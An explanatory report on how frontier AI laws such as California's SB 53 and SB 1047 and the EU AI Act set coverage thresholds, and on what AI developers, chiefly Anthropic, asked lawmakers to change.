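# What AI developers have asked lawmakers to cover: thresholds and scope in frontier AI legislation

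## What is a coverage threshold, and how does it differ from a company's safety level?

Frontier AI legislation regulates the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that develop them. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all contain such rules. Few companies build these models, so each law needs a coverage threshold, a test that determines which models or companies the law applies to. For example, SB 53 requires a company above its highest threshold to publish a document on how it manages catastrophic risk and to send the state regular summaries of its risk assessments. A company below that threshold doesn't have to do either. The developers with the most at stake, including Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, have been telling lawmakers since 2023 where they would like the thresholds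 set.

Some of these companies also grade their own models for danger. Anthropic calls its grades AI Safety Levels, and OpenAI uses "High" and "Critical". A model's grade determines which safeguards it needs. The grade has no legal force unless a statute gives it some, and developers and lawmakers have argued about whether statutes should.

Drafters have mostly wanted narrow coverage. The California legislature wrote in its findings for SB 53 that it meant to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It added that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk too, and that the state may then need another law. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) archives the full text of the statute.

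### Five kinds of threshold

A compute threshold is a cutoff based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training used more than 10^26 FLOP. That total includes any computing the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model.

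A training-cost threshold is set in money rather than in computing operations. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, dealt with models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Because the price of an operation changes, the amount of compute that a fixed sum buys changes over time.

A company-size threshold is based on the developer's revenue or spending, and scholars call rules of this kind "entity-based". SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for a "large frontier developer", whose annual gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A parent company's revenue therefore counts toward a small laboratory's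 total, but an investor's revenue does not unless the investor controls the laboratory.

Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do, and they are rarer in government texts. The clearest American example is an executive order of June 2026. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a classified benchmarking process measures models' cyber capabilities to identify "covered frontier models". The framework for those models is voluntary, and the order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

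A harm threshold usually determines which risks and incidents a law covers, while other tests determine which companies it covers. In SB 53, a "catastrophic risk" must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The law requires the developers it covers to plan for risks of this size, but not for smaller ones.

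### Joining two tests by "and" or by "or"

Many coverage rules combine tests, and whether a rule joins them with "and" or "or" matters as much as the numbers. The example below applies SB 53's two figures, 10^26 FLOP and $500 million, to three invented companies in three different ways.

| Company | Largest model it trained | Annual revenue | Compute alone | Compute and revenue | Compute or revenue |
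|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $40 million | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Supermarket chain | 10^22 FLOP | $60 billion | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Large AI laboratory | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $5 billion | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Adding a test with "and" can shrink the covered group but never enlarge it, while adding one with "or" has the opposite effect. A drafter would hesitate to join revenue and compute tests with "or" alone, because the rule would then cover any big business, such as the supermarket, that had trained a small model for its own use.

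SB 53 applies its lighter duties to developers that meet its compute threshold and its heavier duties only to those that also meet its revenue threshold. The start-up in the table would be a "frontier developer". It would have to publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, and refrain from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It would not have to write a safety framework, because only large frontier developers must do so.

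The reporting duties in President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered any model that met either of two thresholds. The general threshold was training compute above 10^26 FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 FLOP.

A company's request for a higher revenue threshold can look like a large concession to industry but exempt nobody. This happens when a law covers only developers that meet both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, and every developer that meets the compute threshold would also meet the proposed revenue threshold.

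### Where 10^26 and 10^25 come from

The 10^26 figure entered American policy as a temporary default. Section 4.2(b) of the 2023 order (Federal Register, 2023) required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models were subject to reporting and to keep the definition up to date, and it applied 10^26 until the Secretary did so. The section does not explain the choice of number. It also required reports on computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, and a cluster running at that maximum would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. SB 53 uses the same number, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out.

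The European threshold is ten times lower and serves a slightly different purpose. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties for systemic risk. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* treats compute as one approximation of capability and calls for regulators to adjust the initial threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. It does not explain how 10^25 was derived. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact, so the EU rule, too, has alternative criteria.

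### How a safety level works

Anthropic released the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's independent summary, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, says that this version set out the safeguards each level of capability would require, and that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

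The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines an AI Safety Level (ASL) Standard as a set of protections against misuse of a model and theft of its weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine what the model does). When this edition took effect, all of Anthropic's models had to meet ASL-2. To find out whether a new model needs more protection, the company first checks whether it is "notably more capable" than the last model that went through full testing. A model qualifies if its results on automated tests in risky domains correspond to a fourfold rise in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better algorithms), or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements have accumulated. If neither condition holds, and the officer in charge of the policy does not ask for more testing, testing can stop there.

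Otherwise Anthropic comprehensively assesses the model against its capability thresholds. One of these, CBRN-3, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic concludes that the model falls sufficiently short of every threshold, ASL-2 remains in force. If it cannot reach that conclusion, it treats the model as if it had crossed a threshold. It then moves to the ASL-3 safeguards, assesses whether they are good enough, and tests the model again to confirm that it does not need ASL-4.

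Doubt therefore counts against the model. This rule is somewhat strict, but Anthropic also decides how much doubt is too much. That difficulty became clear with another threshold, AI R&D-4, which a model reaches once it could do the whole job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher. In February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but conceded on its policy's update page that ruling the threshold out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic rewrote the policy and kept the levels only as names for safeguards already in use.

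OpenAI's counterpart is the Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines "High" capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" as one that could introduce unprecedented new pathways. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on internal test results and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. After gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, because the model, if suitably equipped, could discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. Another evaluator with the same August results might reasonably have decided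 sooner or later than OpenAI did.

### A number against a judgement

A statutory coverage threshold is usually a fixed number that an outsider can check. Under SB 53, for example, whether a company is a large frontier developer depends on its training compute and revenue. These figures are not always public, and there is some dispute over what counts as training compute. The EU's recital includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, which California's definition does not mention by name. Still, an auditor or a court with the right records could determine whether a company is covered without judging how dangerous its model is. To assign a safety level, the developer itself must make that judgment for each model.

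California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how complex that determination is, and whether outside parties can verify it. Safety levels do badly by these criteria because the company has to build a model before it can test it, the tests are elaborate, and much of the evidence stays inside the company.

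A compute threshold is a number that can be checked, but it measures danger only indirectly. If better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with a tenth of the computing, the threshold will miss the resulting model until someone amends it. A company's safety level is meant to track the capability itself and can change quickly, but the company can redefine the levels as well as change a model's level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after Astra neared the Critical threshold.

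The word "usually" allows for cases where governments make their own judgements. The Commission does so when it designates a model below 10^25 FLOP, and the American order of June 2026 relies on classified benchmarks, which ordinary outsiders cannot check. These judgements differ from a company's safety level because a public authority has the final say.

SB 53's coverage thresholds are fixed numbers that determine which companies must write a safety framework. Each company then defines its own capability thresholds in that framework. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the legal terms separate from their own. In a footnote to the July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain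 how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and left its own levels in the Preparedness Framework.

### How to read influence from documents

Judging whether a developer shaped a threshold requires the company's request, the bill's text before and after that request, and the legislature's recorded reason for the change. The request is typically a letter or a policy paper. The reason may appear in a committee analysis, a statute's findings or a governor's veto message.

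An earlier California Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 gives the harm threshold as death or serious injury to more than 100 people. The enacted law sets it at more than 50, which widened the range of risks that companies must manage. Comparing the two versions does not show who wanted the change.

A match between a company's request and a law is some evidence that the company influenced the law, but it does not prove cause. The company and the legislature may have drawn on the same source. A developer that asked California for a 10^26 threshold in 2025 would have got it, but the number had appeared in a federal order two years earlier. Other people may also have asked for the same thing. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened an expert working group to craft a policy framework for frontier models, and SB 53's findings credit that group with sound principles (California Assembly Committee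 on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Companies can also see how a bill is developing and request what its author already intends to do.

If a bill doesn't match what a company asked for in writing, that is weak evidence that the company didn't influence it. Lobbyists hold private meetings that leave no letter, and a company that demands a bill's withdrawal may get a milder bill instead.

Developers can also influence legislation through their own practices, without asking lawmakers for anything. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, and GovAI describes such frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. This is good evidence that developers' practices shaped the duties in these laws, but it reveals very little about the coverage thresholds, which are set separately.

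The evidence that a company influenced a bill is strongest when the company proposes a specific figure that was in no earlier draft or public proposal, the next draft includes that figure, and the committee credits the company's letter in its analysis. The dates also matter, because a letter of support sent after the wording was settled cannot have influenced it. Such a letter shows that the company finds the bill acceptable.

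## What did developers ask for in California's SB 1047, and what did they get?

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, and by July it was in the Assembly, where most of the argument with developers took place. The bill is useful for judging influence because Anthropic sent the Assembly a detailed list of requested changes after one draft was published and before the next. Readers can compare each request with the changes Wiener made three weeks later.

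### What the bill required in July 2024, and of whom

Until 2027, the bill would apply to a model whose training both used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. Orrick (2024), a law firm, explained that the developer would estimate the cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began. Salaries and data therefore wouldn't count toward the $100 million.

At a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 operations costs exactly $100 million and so reaches both thresholds at once. Below that price, coverage depends on the cost threshold, and above it, on the compute threshold. At half that price, for example, a run of 10^26 operations costs $50 million and is not covered, and a developer has to exceed 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applies. Orrick knew of no publicly disclosed model above the compute threshold in July 2024, so the bill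 was aimed at models that companies had yet to release.

The bill could also cover a company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further on additional data). In July, the threshold for this was 3 × 10^25 operations, regardless of cost. Developers of freely downloadable models and the start-ups that adapt them worried more about this provision than about the main threshold.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down fully, and write a safety framework, which the bill called a safety and security protocol. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the framework had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". It also had to name tests sufficient to provide that assurance.

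SB 1047 set a high threshold for harm. Its definition of critical harm covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or an act by a model that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A catch-all clause added other harms of comparable severity. The bill prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

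The official digest of the July text, which Plural Policy reproduces, lists further duties, including a certificate of compliance signed under penalty of perjury and, from 2028, a yearly outside audit. Developers had to report a safety incident within 72 hours. Companies running large computing clusters had to check the identity and intentions of customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. These companies and the developers also had to publish uniform prices.

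A new Frontier Model Division, inside California's Government Operations Agency, would oversee all this. From 2027 it would also revise the compute thresholds every year, and Orrick noted that it could raise or lower them. The Attorney General could sue, and the Privacy Committee's June analysis put the maximum civil penalty at 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

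The committee thought these requirements were "not onerous". It pointed out that developers already claimed to carry out similar risk assessments, and that only new legislation could change the $100 million part of the threshold. The Division could change only the compute figure.

### Anthropic's letter of 23 July

Anthropic (2024) sent a "support if amended" letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The company opposed the bill as it stood but promised to support it if the legislature made every change on its list. If the legislature made only some of them, Anthropic "may or may not" support the result.

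Anthropic agreed with the bill's premise. It said that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risk, and that the bill's central idea resembled what Anthropic already did under its Responsible Scaling Policy. It wanted to keep a "safety core", in which a developer has a plan, is honest about it, and has a reason to make it work. It wanted to cut or narrow most of the rest.

Anthropic drew on its own experience to argue against detailed state standards. Its senior staff, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic called such policies "wet clay" and feared that a statute might lock the industry into bad practices. It also noted that the proposed state agencies had no firsthand experience building frontier models.

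Anthropic therefore asked California to require any company that spent more than $100 million training a model to write and publish a safety framework. The state would have had no control over the framework's contents, so each company would have set its own safety levels.

The company would have let the state act before any harm occurred only if a developer failed to write, publish or implement its framework, if it made materially false statements about the framework, or if there was an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety. The state could not have penalised a developer simply because it thought the developer's tests were weak.

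Anthropic wanted liability after a catastrophe to replace the role it proposed taking away from regulators. If a defect in a developer's framework materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model. In its letter, Anthropic compared the developer with the manufacturer of a laptop used by a terrorist. Courts don't blame the manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent the misuse, but Anthropic argued that a developer can train an AI system to refuse. It asked for a clause making the quality of the framework a factor in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

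Anthropic asked the legislature to remove the Frontier Model Division, which it considered unnecessary because there would be fewer standards to set. Under its proposal, the Government Operations Agency could instead raise the coverage threshold, after public notice and comment, as people learned more about the risks of large models. This would let the agency narrow the law's coverage, but expanding it would require new legislation.

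For fine-tuning, Anthropic proposed a threshold of $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. It said this would be more objective and predictable than the existing rule and would limit the duties to larger companies with more resources. It also asked for 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours, arguing that the shorter deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident.

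Anthropic also asked lawmakers to remove the pricing rule, the customer checks and the references to perjury, and to narrow the protection for whistleblowers. It wanted the definition of critical harm to exclude military and intelligence operations in line with US national security objectives, and to drop its catch-all clause. The company preferred "full securing" to the bill's provision allowing a court to order a model's deletion. Under full securing, the developer would delete all but a few highly protected copies of the weights.

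Anthropic based its own proposal on 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million, which it described as the initial thresholds. It did not ask to change these figures or the $500 million harm threshold. It disputed how much a company above the initial thresholds should have to do, and who could punish it for falling short.

### What the August text contained

The Appropriations Committee passed the bill with amendments on 15 August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the July bill and with the version both houses passed at the end of August, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

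| Anthropic's request | July 2024 bill | Bill passed in August 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No state control over the contents of a safety framework | Must give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm | Law still lists required contents, but the standard is "reasonable care" | Partly adopted |
| Pre-harm enforcement only for publishing and following a framework, honesty about it, and imminent catastrophic risk | State can seek penalties without any harm | Main penalties require harm or imminent risk; court orders can enforce the whole bill | Partly adopted |
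| Quality of the framework counts when a court judges reasonable care after a catastrophe | No such provision | Quality is one of four factors | Adopted |
| No Frontier Model Division | New Division | Division removed; an existing agency takes over its main powers | Partly adopted |
| Agency may raise the coverage threshold | Division may move the compute figure up or down | Existing agency may move the compute figure up or down | Partly adopted |
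| Fine-tuning threshold of $10 million or 10% of original cost, whichever is greater | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 × 10^25 FLOP and more than $10 million | Partly adopted |
| 15 days to report incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | Refused |
| No uniform pricing rule | Included | Removed | Adopted |
| No customer checks by cluster operators | Included | Included | Refused |
| No references to perjury | Certificate under penalty of perjury | Ordinary statement of compliance | Adopted |
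| Whistleblower rules limited to direct employees and to framework breaches or false statements | Broader | Lighter duties for contractors; protection still broad | Mostly refused |

Several of the "partly adopted" results hide larger differences than the label suggests.

The final bill set nine requirements for a developer's safety framework. For instance, the developer had to describe how its tests dealt with later modifications to the model and under what conditions it would shut the model down. The framework also had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. Anthropic had wanted to let companies decide such content themselves. The bill still left developers most of the technical choices, because it didn't specify which capabilities should trigger which safeguards or require the state to approve the framework.

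The legislature narrowed penalties further than Anthropic had asked in one respect. Anthropic would have allowed enforcement against a developer that failed to publish a framework or lied about it. In the final bill, the main civil penalty applied only to a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk to public safety. A developer whose failure to publish caused no such harm or risk would have faced a court order, but not that penalty. The penalty was now a share of the model's computing cost. For a $100 million training run, it could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

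The legislature also moved up the start of outside audits, from 2028 in the July bill to January 2026 in the August version, which required the Government Operations Agency to write binding rules for auditors. Anthropic had not mentioned audits in its July letter.

Although the Frontier Model Division was abolished, the bill still assigned its three main jobs (updating the compute thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors) to the Government Operations Agency. The Board of Frontier Models, which was to have supervised the Division, stayed and grew from five members to nine. The agency could not put new regulations or guidance into effect without the board's approval.

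### How the threshold changes would have worked

Anthropic wanted an agency that could raise the coverage threshold but not lower it. The bill gave an agency the power to do both. The agency had to update the compute figures each year so that the bill covered models posing a significant risk of critical harm.

Still, the power to lower the main threshold was limited because the $100 million test stayed in place. Suppose computing costs fifty cents per 10^18 operations. A model then has to use more than 2 × 10^26 operations to cost over $100 million. If the agency cut the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, the bill would cover no additional models, since any model between those figures would cost too little. A cut would matter only if 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million. Computing prices were falling, so the refusal of Anthropic's request would have made little practical difference.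 The bill also adjusted the $100 million for consumer inflation from 2026. Raising the compute threshold, by contrast, could exempt models at almost any computing price.

For fine-tuning, Anthropic's "whichever is greater" formula set a threshold that rises with the cost of the original model, while the legislature set a flat $10 million, adjusted for inflation. If a company spent $60 million and 6 × 10^25 operations fine-tuning a model that cost another company $1 billion, it would meet both fine-tuning tests in the August bill and become a developer with the full set of duties. Under Anthropic's formula, the threshold would be $100 million, and the company would have none of those duties.

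Anthropic's proposal mainly protected companies that adapt very expensive models. For a cheaper original model, it could cover companies that the August bill exempted. Suppose the original cost $101 million, and a company spends $20 million and 2 × 10^25 operations on fine-tuning it. The August bill exempted this company because it stayed below 3 × 10^25 operations. Anthropic's threshold would be $10.1 million, so the company would have been covered if the cost test had replaced the compute test.

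The $10 million threshold mattered more for the future than for 2024. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, a run of 3 × 10^25 operations costs $30 million, so any developer who met the compute threshold also met the cost threshold. But from 2027 the agency could have lowered the compute threshold, though not the cost threshold. Calvin stressed that the cost threshold was fixed, and said the amendment would protect open-source developers from ever taking on duties through small fine-tuning runs.

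This figure is also the best evidence that Anthropic's letter affected the bill's coverage. Neither the committee's June analysis nor Orrick's July summary includes a dollar threshold for fine-tuning. Anthropic proposed $10 million on 23 July, and the 15 August amendments included that amount. This is probably not a coincidence, although others may have suggested the same round number. Calvin attributes the amendments to talks with industry, academics and open-source developers, without singling out Anthropic. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* reports that Wiener relied partly on the company's input.

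The evidence is weaker for the other changes. Many people disliked the perjury clause and the new Division, and Calvin says complaints from start-ups as well as larger companies led to the pricing rule's removal.

### "Halfway"

Anthropic (2024) wrote again on 21 August, this time to Governor Newsom in a letter signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He judged the amended bill to be "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and thought that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was not certain of this. He did not explicitly ask the governor to sign the bill. Newspapers and trade publications tended to describe the letter as support, which slightly overstates what he wrote.

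Amodei said the bill's thresholds had been "extensively debated" and that they clearly focused on models requiring substantial resources. He thought they would affect Anthropic and other large laboratories but largely exempt smaller companies, and that a company like his could probably manage the burden.

Amodei still objected to the bill's enforcement provisions. The Attorney General could still ask a court to enforce any part of the bill before harm occurred. The Government Operations Agency could influence developers' conduct indirectly by issuing guidance on frameworks and binding rules for auditors. As best he understood, this arrangement would not lead to unnecessary pre-harm enforcement, but he found the wording ambiguous. He also listed the customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and the whistleblower rules as unresolved. Although California did not extend the deadline in 2024, it adopted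 a 15-day deadline in SB 53 the following year.

Amodei praised the bill for requiring companies to adopt some framework "whose details are up to them". The bill set nine requirements for the framework, so companies had less freedom than his description implies. His praise still suggests that Anthropic could accept a list of required topics, as long as the company decided what to write under each.

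### Did Anthropic's changes gut the bill?

Some supporters of the original bill thought the changes Anthropic requested in its letter would gut it. SB 1047 was meant to prevent catastrophes, mainly by letting the state challenge a developer whose precautions were inadequate before anything went wrong. Anthropic wanted to remove most of that power and rely on developers' fear of being sued after a catastrophe. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, a lawsuit would come too late for the victims.

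Liability can also deter a company only up to the amount the company can pay. Suppose a developer is worth $20 billion and its model contributes to a disaster that does $300 billion of damage. The company can't pay more than it has, so its owners lose no more than they would in a $20 billion disaster, and liability gives them no extra incentive to prevent the larger one. A fine for skipping a safety test avoids this problem because the company can afford it and the state can impose it before the model does any harm.

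Critics also doubted that a court would judge a safety framework better than a specialist agency. Judges and juries, like regulators, don't build frontier models. Anthropic's own timetable also makes its position harder to defend, because serious misuse could occur before prescriptive rules were in place. In his August letter, Amodei warned of such misuse in perhaps one to three years and suggested that prescriptive rules might make sense in perhaps two to three.

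Anthropic replied that premature rules can be worse than none. If nobody yet knows which tests reveal a dangerous capability, requiring particular tests may make companies focus on the wrong ones. The company argued that developers understood their own systems best and would look harder for effective safeguards if they had to answer for the results. Its July proposal also kept a power to act before harm occurred in the most urgent cases. In August, Amodei conceded that publishing frameworks was not enough alone, because a company could publish a very weak one. Besides liability, he suggested insurance regulation or private regulators with a stake in preventing catastrophes. Insurance would help with the $300 billion disaster only if an insurer were willing to cover it.

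Calvin, speaking for a sponsor of the bill, defended the amendments, writing that the new limit on civil penalties clarified and narrowed liability "in a manner that still protects public safety". He also pointed out that courts already grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the state kept a remedy for the most important cases.

The word "gutted" fits the changes Anthropic's letter requested better than it fits the bill that passed. Under the August text, a developer still could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop it. Annual audits remained and would start sooner. But the bill lost a real deterrent, because a company that skipped precautions without causing harm or imminent danger no longer risked a large fine, and most such failures cause neither at first.

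### OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft and Musk

OpenAI opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener on 21 August, the same day Amodei wrote to Newsom. Kwon argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because it affected national security and American competitiveness. He warned that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised any provision of the bill. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the US Senate in 2023 that he favoured licensing powerful models, so the company did not oppose all regulation.

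Kwon's objection is little evidence of where OpenAI wanted the threshold, because if the federal government should do the regulating, a state law is wrong whether its threshold is 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP. Amodei came to a different conclusion. He agreed that national security risks might in theory be best handled federally, but doubted that Congress would act in time.

Meta objected to the bill's substance. In a letter to lawmakers quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, said the bill would make AI less safe, endanger the open-source models that small businesses use, and "rely on standards that do not exist". Anthropic made a similar complaint about standards, but concluded that companies should write their own and answer for the consequences, while Sherman used it to argue against the whole bill.

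Meta had a particular reason to care about open models because it released the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. A developer can withdraw a model or block a user if it keeps the model on its own servers, but not once outsiders have copies of the weights. In June, the Privacy Committee had addressed the worry about a compulsory kill switch by noting that the shutdown duty applied only to models that a developer controlled. Meta could still be liable, however, for what others did with a downloaded model.

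The AI Alliance, an industry group that Meta and IBM founded, connected this problem to the compute threshold. Campus Technology reports that the group feared the bill would freeze open-source AI at its 2024 level, because no open model had yet reached 10^26 operations and developers might choose never to release one that did. This is a serious objection to a size threshold, because companies decide whether to release a model's weights, and a threshold gives them a reason to keep their open models just below it.

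Opponents also said that the bill should regulate misuse rather than models, and that its thresholds would burden smaller developers. The second claim is doubtful if it refers to the bill's direct duties. A company that can spend more than $100 million on the computing for a single model is not small in any ordinary sense, and after August, fine-tuning a model would have brought duties only if the company spent more than $10 million on it. Small companies could still have been harmed indirectly if Meta had stopped giving them large models for free.

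Google also expressed concerns in a letter to Wiener. Campus Technology's list of opponents includes OpenAI, Meta, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, but not Google or Microsoft. Both belonged to TechNet, a trade association that opposed the bill along with the California Chamber of Commerce and the Chamber of Progress. TechNet's opposition is poor evidence of what either company would have accepted, and it does not show that either wanted a particular threshold.

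Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building large models, supported the bill. He wrote on X on 26 August that it was a "tough call" but that California "should probably pass" the bill. He compared AI with other products that may endanger the public and that governments already regulate. Musk asked for no change to the coverage rules, though xAI was spending enough on computing to expect that they would apply to it.

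The companies likely to fall under the bill disagreed about whether it should become law, but hardly any publicly proposed a different number for the main threshold. Anthropic came closest by asking for a power to raise the threshold.

### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to Tech Policy Press. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The law firm Foley (2024) noted that his concerns were about which models the bill covered.

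In his veto message, Newsom argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it would impose strict standards on even the basic functions of a large model.

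Newsom said that a size threshold covers some harmless uses and misses some harmful models. That is a reason to distrust any threshold based on size, whatever number the legislature picks. Most opponents in the industry had instead feared that the bill would cover too many developers or require too much of them.

Newsom had a point about specialised models. A system trained on biological data may need far less computing power than a general chatbot and still help someone design a pathogen. President Biden's 2023 order had set a separate, lower threshold for such models. SB 1047 had no such threshold, and the Government Operations Agency could not have added one, because its regulations could not extend the bill to models that cost less than $100 million to train. The Privacy Committee had offered that fixed sum as reassurance that the law would stay narrow.

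His argument is weaker as a reason to have no law at all. Small models may be dangerous, but that does not make large ones safe, and a legislature can cover the largest models first and others later. A law that required testing every application of AI for risk would also cover far more companies, including many of the start-ups that opponents of SB 1047 wanted to protect. The legislature openly accepted this trade-off the following year in the findings of SB 53.

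Newsom did not adopt Anthropic's preference for deterrence. He said he agreed with Wiener that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wanted regulation based on evidence about what AI systems could do, and he turned to the expert working group whose principles SB 53 later drew on.

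## Why did Anthropic propose revenue and spending thresholds in 2025?

On 7 July 2025, nine months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Anthropic published an outline of a law on frontier AI. Each covered company would have to publish a safety framework and summarise its test results whenever it released a new model, and would face penalties for lying about whether it followed the framework. Anthropic offered the outline to Congress, the states and other countries, and wanted the law to apply only to the largest developers. In its letters on SB 1047, Anthropic had relied on compute and training cost to identify those developers, and it now added company size.

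### Two figures offered for comment

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) lists five measures that a law could combine: computing power, computing cost, performance on evaluations, annual revenue, and research and development. Anthropic did not say whether a developer would have to meet all five, or which mattered most.

Anthropic gave example figures only for company size. One was annual revenue of around $100 million (SB 1047's $100 million was a training cost). The other was R&D or capital spending of around $1 billion a year. Anthropic said it had discussed these figures internally. It asked start-ups what the thresholds should be and wanted them reviewed periodically as the technology and the industry changed. Neither figure appears in the two-page *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* that accompanied the post. Axios reported the proposal the same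 day and mentioned the revenue figure but not the spending figure.

The "or" between the two examples is ambiguous. It could mean that the law should cover a laboratory that crosses either threshold, or that a legislature should pick one of the two thresholds. A laboratory that sells $20 million of services a year and spends $2 billion on research would be covered under the first reading, but exempt under the second if the legislature picked revenue. Anthropic probably meant the first, because its revised proposal the following June made clear that crossing either threshold was enough (Anthropic, 2026).

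Anthropic said it proposed the thresholds to avoid burdening start-ups and small developers whose models posed little national security or catastrophic risk. Opponents of SB 1047 had warned for much of 2024 of harm to start-ups, and a revenue exemption offers founders reassurance they can check without counting computing operations. The politics of 2025 may also have mattered, though Anthropic did not give them as a reason. Axios described the Trump administration as focused on AI competition and uninterested in strict rules, and a proposal that clearly exempted start-ups had a better chance with such an administration.

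### The argument for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) made a much fuller case for company-size thresholds in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published the same day. They argued that a frontier AI law should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy.

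A separate sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Its wording is illustrative, like Anthropic's own $1 billion figure. The shared date and figure don't show whether either proposal influenced the other.

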